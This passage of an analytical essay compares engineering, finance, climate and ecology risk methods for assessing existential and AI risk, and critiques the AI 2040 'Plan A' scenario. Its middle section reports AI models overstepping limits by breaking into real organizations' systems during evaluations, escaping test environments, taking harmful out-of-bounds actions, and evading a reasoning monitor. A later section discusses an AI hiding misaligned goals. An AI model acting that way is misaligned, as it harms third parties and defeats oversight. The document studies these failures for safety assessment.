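In a probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree runs backwards from a failure, such as the loss of all backup pumps, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If several independent causes must all occur, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small. They use the fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the event tree's branches, then multiply along each path, as in Ord's two-step chains.

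Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Either of two backup pumps can cool the reactor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the reactor overheats once in 10 million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or an error in the maintenance manual. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each pump has a further 0.009 chance of failing on its own, so

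probability that both fail ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900.

The reactor then overheats about once in 900,000 years. The shared cause accounts for 93 percent of the double failures, so adding more pumps hardly helps.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures disable every pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 |
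| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Each extra pump makes a chance combination of separate failures a hundred times less likely, but doesn't protect against the flood that disables all the pumps at once. So the rarer an accident appears when only separate failures are counted, the more of its true probability comes from shared causes. With two pumps, eliminating 90 percent of the separate failures lowers the probability of losing both only from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000, while halving the shared failures lowers it to 1 in 1,700. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded nearly all of the plant's many emergency generators.

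Shared causes also make very low estimates hard to justify. To claim that three pumps all fail only about 1 time in a million, engineers would have to show that no more than about 1 failure in 10,000 disables all three. To be 95 percent confident of this, they would need a record of about 30,000 failures, none of them shared.

Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can list nearly every way an accident could start, that they know how often parts fail, and that the system stays the same long enough for old data to apply. A high-security laboratory partly meets these assumptions because its filters and doors resemble those in other laboratories. But an attacker chooses the weakest barrier, so failures during an attack aren't random. AI meets the assumptions less well because developers often replace their models.

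A completed fault tree provides one row of a hazard list. The shared fraction is also useful in trajectory-based assessment because technology can change it. If it rises from a hundredth to a tenth, the chance of losing both pumps rises from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 900, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the failures of essential institutions could coincide if those institutions come to depend on the same AI models and infrastructure. An assessor who tested each institution separately would not detect this change.

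### Adapting the methods to AI

By 2017, researchers had drawn fault trees for a takeover by superintelligent AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubted that fault trees and event trees would provide much insight on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political interactions as well as failing parts. They reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for AI companies. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, the Delphi technique, and matrices that rank risks by likelihood and consequence.

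Koessler and Schuett left out methods for ensuring hardware reliability and preventing human error in routine tasks, though they noted both might become more relevant. They cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 percent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training one.

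In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 AI companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of which come from established risk management in other industries.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the structure of a probabilistic assessment but doesn't assign probabilities. It traces six AI risks from hazard to event to consequence. For biological weapons, for instance, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The diagrams of these pathways can show where to intervene, but without probabilities, an assessor can't use them to compare the sizes of the risks or calculate a total.

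### Bow ties and failure modes

Koessler and Schuett also recommended bow-tie analysis. The analyst writes the dangerous event in the middle of the page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then adds preventive controls on the left and controls that could limit the damage on the right. For a pathogen release, laboratory inspections go on the left and vaccines on the right.

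A bow tie can also distinguish global from existential catastrophe. If the event in the middle is the collapse of industrial society, the controls on the left affect whether there is a global catastrophe, and those on the right, such as seed stores and preserved knowledge, affect whether people recover. The method assumes a single central event, so it suits a sudden pandemic much better than gradual disempowerment. It can also hide shared causes of failure, such as a war that could stop both inspections and vaccine production.

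In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to set priorities. This works well for a machine with many known parts whose failures have limited consequences. For existential risk, the scale is a serious problem. A failure that could cause extinction might score 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for detection, a total of 50. A moderate fault that scores 5 on everything gets 125 and takes priority.

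FMEA also assumes that harm begins with a part failing, but someone can misuse an AI system that works as its designers intended. Sienicki and Sienicki call their study a failure-mode analysis, but they examine misuse and competition as well as technical faults, and they leave out FMEA's scores.

### Accidents in which every part works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses that weakness by treating safety as a problem of control. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what gives instructions, who carries them out and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst considers four ways it could cause harm:

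- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

The analyst then looks for reasons this might happen. Often the person or machine in control has a mistaken picture of the situation. Suppose a health agency lifts a quarantine because infections appear to be falling, but laboratories take ten days to report results. The agency, the laboratories and the tests may all work as planned, yet the disease spreads.

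*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests traditional techniques for straightforward chains of events, and STPA where feedback and cascades matter. To use STPA, an analyst must be able to draw the control structure. This is realistic for a laboratory or an AI company, but much harder for competing states, because nobody is in charge of them all.

STPA identifies dangerous situations but doesn't estimate their probability, so it can't supply the figures for a table of risk estimates. Repeating the analysis at different technology levels could still help trajectory-based assessment by showing when a control stops working. For example, human review is no longer an effective control if an AI system can complete an attack in an hour and its operators take a day to review its actions.

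### Safety cases

The methods above help analysts look for danger, while a safety case is meant to convince a reviewer that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as a test result or a fault tree. The reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument.

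*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity that each new level of AI capability brings makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release, including isolated computing environments and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research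 to staff use, and again before public release.

A safety case can merely confirm what the people preparing it already believe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review criticized the aircraft's safety case because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. This problem is worse for existential risk, because a mistaken safety case might not be corrected in time to prevent a catastrophe.

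Safety cases suit hazard-based assessment because each covers one system in one setting. But risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. If 20 companies each showed that their systems carried a risk of existential catastrophe of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century could still reach 18 percent. Someone would have to set a limit on the total risk and decide how to divide it among the companies, as a trajectory-based assessor might recommend.

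### A test on a real failure

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that offers a way to compare the methods. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models tried to break into fictional companies' computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

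Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. The two organizations it could initially reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. A risk estimate made in June by counting known incidents of this kind at Anthropic would therefore have been zero.

| Method | What it could have revealed before the tests |
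|---|---|
| Fault tree | One mistake was enough to connect a model to real systems |
| Bow tie | Few controls would limit the damage after that |
| FMEA | The network settings could fail without anyone noticing |
| STPA | Each organization could be wrong about the connection, and nothing would correct it |
| Safety case | Nobody had direct evidence that the test machines were isolated |

STPA fits this failure best because the fault lay between two organizations, and an analyst who drew the whole control structure would have had to ask how Anthropic would learn that its partner's machines were online. The models also made decisions based on a false description of their surroundings, which is the kind of error STPA analysts look for. A safety case would also have worked if the reviewer had insisted on testing the connection, but not if the reviewer had accepted the partner's assurance.

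An FMEA team would have been more likely to overlook the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that a test range with only fictional targets may appear to carry little risk, so the team might have given the network settings a low severity score. A fault tree would have shown how much depended on a single barrier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

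None of these diagrams would have revealed the open connection unless someone had then tested it. Anthropic now expects its partners to check the configuration before every evaluation, a precaution that needs no elaborate analysis. The hardware and routine-task methods that Koessler and Schuett had set aside in 2023 turned out to be quite relevant. Any comparison made in hindsight also makes the methods look more effective than they are, because the analyst already knows where to look. A fairer trial would give teams the plans for several tests, only some of them flawed, and compare what they find.

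Finding the connection would have prevented these break-ins, but it wouldn't have revealed how the models behave when they reach real systems. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised that judgement in an alignment assessment in September. The company found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Testing before release hadn't led the company to expect misbehaviour this severe.

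Experiments on the models could provide some of the probabilities for an event tree. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in a simulated test that it could complete only by going out of bounds. For two newer models, the figure was about 30 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 run in 1,000 creates such a situation with a real connection, and that a monitor misses 1 harmful action in 10. The chance of an unstopped harmful action is then 8 in 100,000 runs for Mythos 5 and 3 in 100,000 for the newer models. Anthropic cautions that its simulations may not predict real-world behaviour.

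Those figures also assume that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the incident records, the one designed to read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. If the same false argument always misled both model and monitor, the Mythos 5 figure would rise tenfold, to 80 in 100,000. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

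OpenAI's models also broke out of a test environment in July, but by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Having models try to escape under supervision might have revealed that flaw, but checking the settings wouldn't have.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better analysis can't prevent every major accident. His normal accident theory, which Cooke outlines in an introduction to risk research for forecasters, rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that one part can affect many others in ways operators don't expect or understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can respond. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine into a major accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because the design makes them inevitable, not because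 they are frequent.

Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite remedies. In a complex system, people close to a fault need the freedom to use their own judgment, but a tightly coupled system needs fast central control. Perrow doubted that systems with both properties could be made safe, and recommended abandoning them. Adding safety features may not help, because each one makes the system more complex and may encourage managers to work faster or take more risks.

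Research on high-reliability organizations offers a more hopeful view. Air traffic control and many nuclear plants manage complex, dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Their staff look for small problems before they grow, defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and keep learning from mistakes. Critics of Perrow also say that his theory is vague and hard to test, and that believing accidents are inevitable may discourage people from trying to prevent them.

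Anthropic's open connection is weak evidence for Perrow's theory, because it was a simple mistake that a routine check could have caught. Another problem at the company fits the theory better. In some training runs, Anthropic accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide their thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in software that had become messy over time. The company responded much as a high-reliability organization would, freezing changes to its training environments for about a month and flagging more than 10 percent of the environments for repair.

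The high-reliability view is persuasive for organizations that deal with similar problems every day and can learn from small failures. It is less persuasive for existential risk, because the technology keeps changing and nobody would be left to learn from the worst failure. Perrow's theory fits trajectory-based assessment, because technological progress often makes systems more complex and more tightly coupled. Research on high-reliability organizations suggests that the hazard rate at a given technology level also depends on how well people run those systems.

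### Insurers' catastrophe models

After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several American insurers in 1992, the industry relied less on past claims and more on simulation. A typical catastrophe model has four parts. The first generates thousands of possible storms, each with a yearly rate. The second records the insured buildings and their locations, the third estimates the damage each storm would do to them, and the fourth converts that damage into claims. The first three parts correspond closely to hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but insurers quantify them.

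The insurer finds the chance of a very large loss by adding up the yearly rates of all the storms that would cause one. If the total is 0.006 a year, the chance of at least one such loss in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.006), or about 0.6 percent. The same calculation converts cumulative risk into a probability of existential catastrophe.

Insurers already plan for annual probabilities close to some estimates of existential risk. European insurers have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Ord's estimate of existential risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 1 in 550 a year. For storms, insurers can model such rare losses because they have records of many smaller storms and understand the physics of large ones. Similar records and understanding are partly available for pandemics and asteroid impacts, but not for loss of control over AI. Insurers also have little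 commercial reason to model losses far beyond what would bankrupt them.

Like hazard lists, catastrophe models can be incomplete. Early estimates of the losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were too low partly because standard models didn't include the failure of the New Orleans levees. For existential risk, the most important damage may come after the initial disaster, through famine or the loss of institutions, which models of building damage and insurance claims don't cover.

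Insurers can also simulate the same set of storms hitting a city as it was in 1990 and as it is today. Any difference in losses then comes from changes in the city. For trajectory-based assessment, researchers could similarly simulate one set of pathogens spreading in societies at different technology levels, each with its own travel patterns, vaccine technology and food reserves. This would show whether society is becoming more or less vulnerable to those pathogens. It would leave out pathogens that people learn to make only at a later level, so researchers would need to estimate separately how the hazards change.

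## Methods from climate science, finance, ecology and forecasting

Climate scientists, bank regulators, ecologists and technology forecasters study systems that change during the assessment, so their methods might suit trajectory-based assessment better than most engineering methods. Climate scientists, for example, have to look a century ahead, and how much the planet warms over that time depends on what people decide to burn. An insurer, by contrast, can assume that a city will stay much the same for the year a policy covers.

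### Climate pathways

Some climate researchers develop several possible pathways for population, income, energy use and emissions, and others run climate models on each one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used five main pathways in its 2021 report. For the pathway with the lowest emissions, its best estimate of warming by the end of the century was 1.4°C, with a very likely range of 1.0 to 1.8°C. For the highest, it was 4.4°C, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. Each estimate assumes that emissions follow the given pathway, and the panel did not assign probabilities to the pathways themselves.

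Readers often miss that distinction. Many studies treated the highest-emissions pathway as "business as usual", and in 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that this pathway had become increasingly implausible.

The same split would make disagreements about existential risk easier to locate. If the pathways cover every possibility and don't overlap,

probability of catastrophe = sum over pathways of (probability of the pathway × probability of catastrophe on it).

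Two assessors can agree on how dangerous a technology is on each path and still reach different estimates of the total risk, because they disagree about how likely each path is. For example, both might put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent on a slow path, 10 percent on a medium path and 30 percent on a fast one. If the first assessor gives the three paths probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the total risk is 9 percent. If the second reverses those weights, it is 21.5 percent.

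Beard and colleagues argue that people who set priorities or compare risks need numbers as well as a map of possible futures. They would combine the futures into an integrated assessment that also covers how resilient global systems are. They add that assessing a risk can change it, since a frightening estimate may prompt people to act. Pathways can represent this effect fairly well because they can include the response.

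Climate pathways work because emissions are a good driver of warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and warming rises almost in proportion to the total emitted, by about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. Technology has no equivalent driver, though the best candidate for AI is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Companies can count it, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

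But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. Compute also doesn't indicate whether a model designs vaccines or pathogens, and it is at best an indirect guide to progress in biotechnology. A usable set of technology pathways would need several drivers, perhaps including algorithmic efficiency, the cost of making DNA and spending on protection. The pathway format transfers well, but nobody has found a relationship between these drivers and existential risk comparable to the one between emissions and warming.

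### Integrated assessment and damage functions

Integrated assessment models add economics to the pathways. The modeller links economic output to emissions, emissions to warming, and warming to economic losses, then looks for the policy that makes people best off over time. The economist William Nordhaus used one such model, DICE, to estimate in 2017 that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide caused about $31 of harm.

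The weakest part of climate-economy models such as DICE is the damage function, the formula that turns warming into economic losses. In the 2016 version of DICE, warming of T°C reduces output by 0.236 × T² percent. Most of the evidence behind such formulas concerns warming of about 3°C or less. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a curve that is similar in that range but much steeper beyond it.

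| Warming | Loss of output, DICE 2016 | Loss of output, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |

Observations at low levels of warming can't show which curve is right at 6°C. Robert Pindyck, also an economist, complained in 2013 that modellers had more or less made up their damage functions. Measuring damage as a share of output also hides catastrophe. At 12°C of warming, the DICE formula gives a loss of 34 percent of output. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for a century and then lost 34 percent would still be almost five times its present size, though much of the Earth might be too hot for people to survive outdoors.

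Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model has the same structure as Nordhaus's climate-economy model, with technology in place of emissions and a hazard-rate formula in place of the damage function. It avoids the problem of treating catastrophe as a loss of income, because a catastrophe in their model ends civilization. Lack of data is a worse problem for them than for Nordhaus, who at least had data on mild warming. Integrated assessment is therefore much more useful for finding which assumptions a policy depends on than for choosing a precise rate of progress.

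### Stress tests

A bank stress test estimates which banks would survive a given shock, without estimating how probable the shock is. Regulators specify a severe recession, each bank's losses are estimated loan by loan or by type of loan, and regulators check whether the bank would have enough capital left. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies against two years of deep recession. They estimated losses of about 600 billion dollars and told ten of the companies to raise a total of 75 billion dollars in new capital.

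A stress test can only reveal weaknesses that its designers think to include. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5 percent. Three months later, governments had to rescue it because it had run out of short-term funding, which the test had not measured.

To test a society against a technological shock, an assessor would need a scenario, an inventory of reserves, a model of how the shock depletes them, and a pass mark. For example, a hypothetical city has stored enough food for 30 days of normal consumption. A cyberattack cuts deliveries to 40 percent of normal for 60 days, and rationing cuts consumption to 80 percent. The city uses 0.4 days' worth of its stores each day, or 24 days' worth in all, so the food lasts and the city passes. If the attack also cuts off electricity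 and a third of the stored food spoils, the remaining 20 days' worth runs out on day 50.

A stress test also requires someone with the authority to demand the data and to make a city that fails fix the problem, as bank regulators can. Think tanks already use the term "stress test" more loosely. CFG's *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can stress-test their policies against a range of futures.

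Stress testing is one of the easiest methods to adopt, particularly for food, power and health care, where reserves can be counted. It suits the study of vulnerability better than either of the other approaches. It doesn't estimate probabilities, and it is little help against a superintelligent adversary, which could look for whatever the scenario left out.

### Models of contagion

An ordinary stress test treats each bank separately. In a network model, the analyst lists what the banks owe one another, assumes that one of them fails, and subtracts the unpaid debts from its lenders' capital. If that bankrupts any lenders, the analyst repeats the calculation for their creditors until no more banks fail.

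A simplified version shows why connection can be so dangerous. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R is 0.5, one failure leads to a total of two failures. The total is ten when R is 0.9 and a hundred when R is 0.99. When R is 1 or above, a single failure can spread through most of the network. A society could therefore grow steadily more connected for decades with little visible effect, then become dangerously fragile after a small further increase in connection.

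Helmut Elsinger, Alfred Lehar and Martin Summer applied a network model to Austrian banks in 2006 and found that contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of the banking system. Most of the danger came from banks holding similar assets and losing money at the same time. Nuclear engineers found the same problem of shared causes in their backup pumps.

The method assumes that the analyst knows the links and that they stay the same during a crisis. Central banks can require lenders to report their largest loans. No comparable register records which hospitals, farms and power stations depend on which software, and firms may not know their own suppliers' suppliers. People also change the links when they panic, by withdrawing money or banning exports. The models could work for electricity grids and major supply chains if governments collected the data. For the whole global system, they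 are more useful for deciding which connections to cut than for estimating probabilities.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake, forest or fishery is about to change abruptly. Near some tipping points, the forces that return a system to normal grow weaker, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one time step later, then

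next deviation = φ × current deviation + new random shock,

variance of the deviations = variance of the shocks / (1 − φ²).

When φ is 0.5, the variance of the deviations is 1.3 times that of the shocks. The ratio rises to 5.3 when φ is 0.9 and to about 10 when φ is 0.95. Deviations also last longer as φ rises, so each measurement is more like the one before, a property called autocorrelation. An ecologist removes the long-term trend from the data, calculates the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window and checks whether they are rising.

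Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested whether warning signs would precede an ecological shift in a whole lake in Michigan. They gradually added largemouth bass, which eat smaller fish, until the food web reorganized around the new predator. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete, and they didn't appear in a neighbouring lake that the researchers left alone.

Ordinary monitoring data give much worse results. In 2016 Sarah Burthe and colleagues examined 126 long records of the abundance of marine and freshwater species and sorted the cases into correct warnings, false alarms and misses.

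| Indicator | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

One problem is the amount of data required. An ecologist needs about 200 observations in each of two windows to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence. Collecting them takes 400 years at one observation a year, or about eight years at one a week.

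Early-warning signals also appear only when a system approaches its tipping point slowly and undergoes frequent small disturbances. They give no warning of a sudden large shock or a new invention, so they can't detect an approaching black ball, in Bostrom's metaphor. They could help detect the slow weakening of institutions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis if applied to frequently collected data, such as grid failures, hospital delays or the time markets take to settle after bad news. Given the record of these signals in ecology, an alarm should lead to closer investigation before any drastic action.

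### Scanning, experience curves and trend lines

Technology forecasters use horizon scanning to find developments that few people have noticed. Conservation scientists have run a scan every year since 2009. Panel members consult their networks, submit candidate issues and narrow them down with a version of the Delphi technique. The first scan produced 15 topics, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, which both later became prominent.

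A few successes in a list of 15 are hard to evaluate, because the panel gives no probabilities and nobody has a complete list of what it missed. But horizon scanning takes few resources and is easy to transfer to existential risk. It can move a danger from the row for unforeseen risks in Ord's table to a row of its own, although it can't measure how much unforeseen risk remains.

Under the experience curve known as Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If a laboratory technique costs 10 million dollars and the rate is 20 percent, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 1.1 million dollars. A trajectory-based assessor could use such a curve to estimate when a small group will be able to afford a dangerous capability.

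The method has a fairly good record. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting methods across 62 technologies and found that Wright's law predicted costs best, slightly ahead of assuming a constant percentage fall each year. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues checked older forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Both kinds of trend line were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, but every method underestimated progress for almost every technology.

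Most AI forecasts have also been too low. Extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue. Trend lines can't be used to predict when something new will be invented, and even a correct forecast of cost doesn't show who will use the product or how well others can defend themselves. For trajectory-based assessment, trend lines are among the best evidence about when a technology level will be reached, but not about the hazard rate at that level.

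### A pathway for AI

*AI 2040*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to write something like a climate pathway for AI. The group's earlier *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was a pure forecast. It used trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback to produce a best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

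The new scenario describes Plan A, a policy in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the deal without expecting it to happen, but it presents the deal's effects as predictions. Climate pathways work in roughly the same way, assuming a policy and then projecting its consequences. The group calls the exercise scenario scrutiny, and argues that many proposals turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

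The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the plan, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The group thinks they could find 98.5 percent of these. The governments move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, and governments allow superintelligence only once they trust the results.

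Compute is a better driver in this scenario than in the real world. Regulators hold back new algorithms while the supply of chips keeps growing, so capability depends more closely on chips, which inspectors can count.

Alexander's reasons for not going slower are an argument about the safest speed. International agreements tend to break down. For example, the last US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The missing 1.5 percent of chips might be enough to build a dangerous military AI in somewhat more than a decade. Hardware also keeps improving, so a system that needs a giant data centre today may eventually run on equipment a university can afford. These are all state risks, which grow the longer the delay lasts.

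The plan makes the large assumptions that superintelligence is close and that China will want a deal, mainly because it is behind. Alexander says that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests. Semafor compared the politics to a fairy tale. The economy also changes very fast for a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that GDP grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33 and that only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

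The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The first number is the probability of a pathway and the second is the risk along it, which a pathway assessment estimates separately. If the chance of catastrophe without the deal were 50 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the overall chance would be 48 percent with a 5 percent chance of the deal and 43 percent with a 20 percent chance. In this example, the deal would cut the risk by 35 percentage points if it happened, but because it is unlikely, it lowers the overall risk by only 2 to 7 points.

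The 15 percent is a single judgement about the whole path. It doesn't separate the danger that builds up during the pause from the danger that comes with the transition to superintelligence, so an assessor couldn't use it to decide whether the pause should last five years or twenty. No one knows how long alignment research will take, either. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but plausibly long enough with help from trustworthy AI.

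### Objections to Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the sharpest quantitative criticism, which concerns what would happen if the deal collapsed. The world's stock of chips would keep growing during the pause, about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 5² = 25 times as fast, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 5⁴, or roughly 600, times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

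The harm a failed Plan A could do depends on how high the risk would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would change little. If the risk without a deal were 10 percent, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a failed Plan A could be much worse than no plan.

The scenario proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy both countries' data centres, doing itself enormous damage, or keep its own and join the race. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*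 argues that the equivalent signal for AI would be a panel of experts, who often disagree, agreeing that something dangerous had begun.

The same critic objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In 2031 in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree. The regulators then keep making wise decisions, though no rule ensures this. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement is better than what exists now, and invited proposals for a better one.

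It is also unclear whether both countries would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Better inspection technology doesn't resolve that conflict.

A more general complaint, from the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, is that such stories blur description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disputes most of his criticisms but regrets not keeping the three further apart. It also says that writing a consistent scenario was hard, because ideas that looked good separately often conflicted. Krier's point about detail and this one about consistency both seem right. Writing out the details exposes contradictions,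 but every added detail is also one more thing that could go differently. Ten independent assumptions that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being true.

Critics have proposed other pathways. Forethought would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms advance slowly, because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader suggested dismantling the chip industry altogether, so that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years if the deal broke down. One scenario author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a small hidden project would then matter more.

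Climate scientists compare such alternatives by having many teams run different models on the same set of pathways. Where the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on one team's assumptions. So far, Plan A is closer to one team's run of one pathway. In *Plan A*, co-author Larsen (2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios and says no rival proposal has been worked out publicly in nearly as much depth.

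### When a method transfers

The borrowed methods work best when the assessor has repeated observations to learn from, the driver of the harm can be measured, the relationship between the driver and the harm is stable, and failures are mild enough for people to survive and correct their mistakes. Some parts of existential risk meet these conditions much better than others.

| Subject | Repeated observations | Measurable driver | Stable relationship | Mild failures |
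|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank losses | Many recessions | Unemployment, house prices | Partly | Yes |
| Global warming | Long temperature records | Cumulative emissions | Mostly | So far |
| Food and power supply | Many local shortages | Reserves, spare capacity | Partly | Usually |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents | Cost of the techniques, in part | Weak | Some |
| Loss of control over AI | Incidents in tests | Training compute, in part | Changes with each generation | So far |
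| Total existential hazard rate | None | None agreed | Unknown | No |

Better data could help with the first two conditions, and governments could collect it by requiring companies to report their use of compute or by keeping a register of laboratory accidents. Stability is harder to get, because technological progress changes the relationship the assessor is trying to measure. Banks face a mild form of this problem whenever someone invents a new financial product. Regulators respond by revising the stress test every year, which works as long as the technology doesn't change faster than the test.

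The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Companies have already learned from models that broke out of test environments. But Kokotajlo argues, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, that companies may not be able to keep correcting problems as they appear, because a capable system with the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needed to. The recorded failures would then all be small and corrected until one occurred that nobody could correct.

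## How each approach sets research priorities

Funders and researchers must choose projects long before anyone can measure these risks well. A hazard-based assessment helps them decide which danger to work on, while a trajectory-based assessment helps them decide how to change the way technology develops.

### Ranking dangers or changing the path

Given a list of hazards, the simplest rule is to fund the project that removes the most risk for the money:

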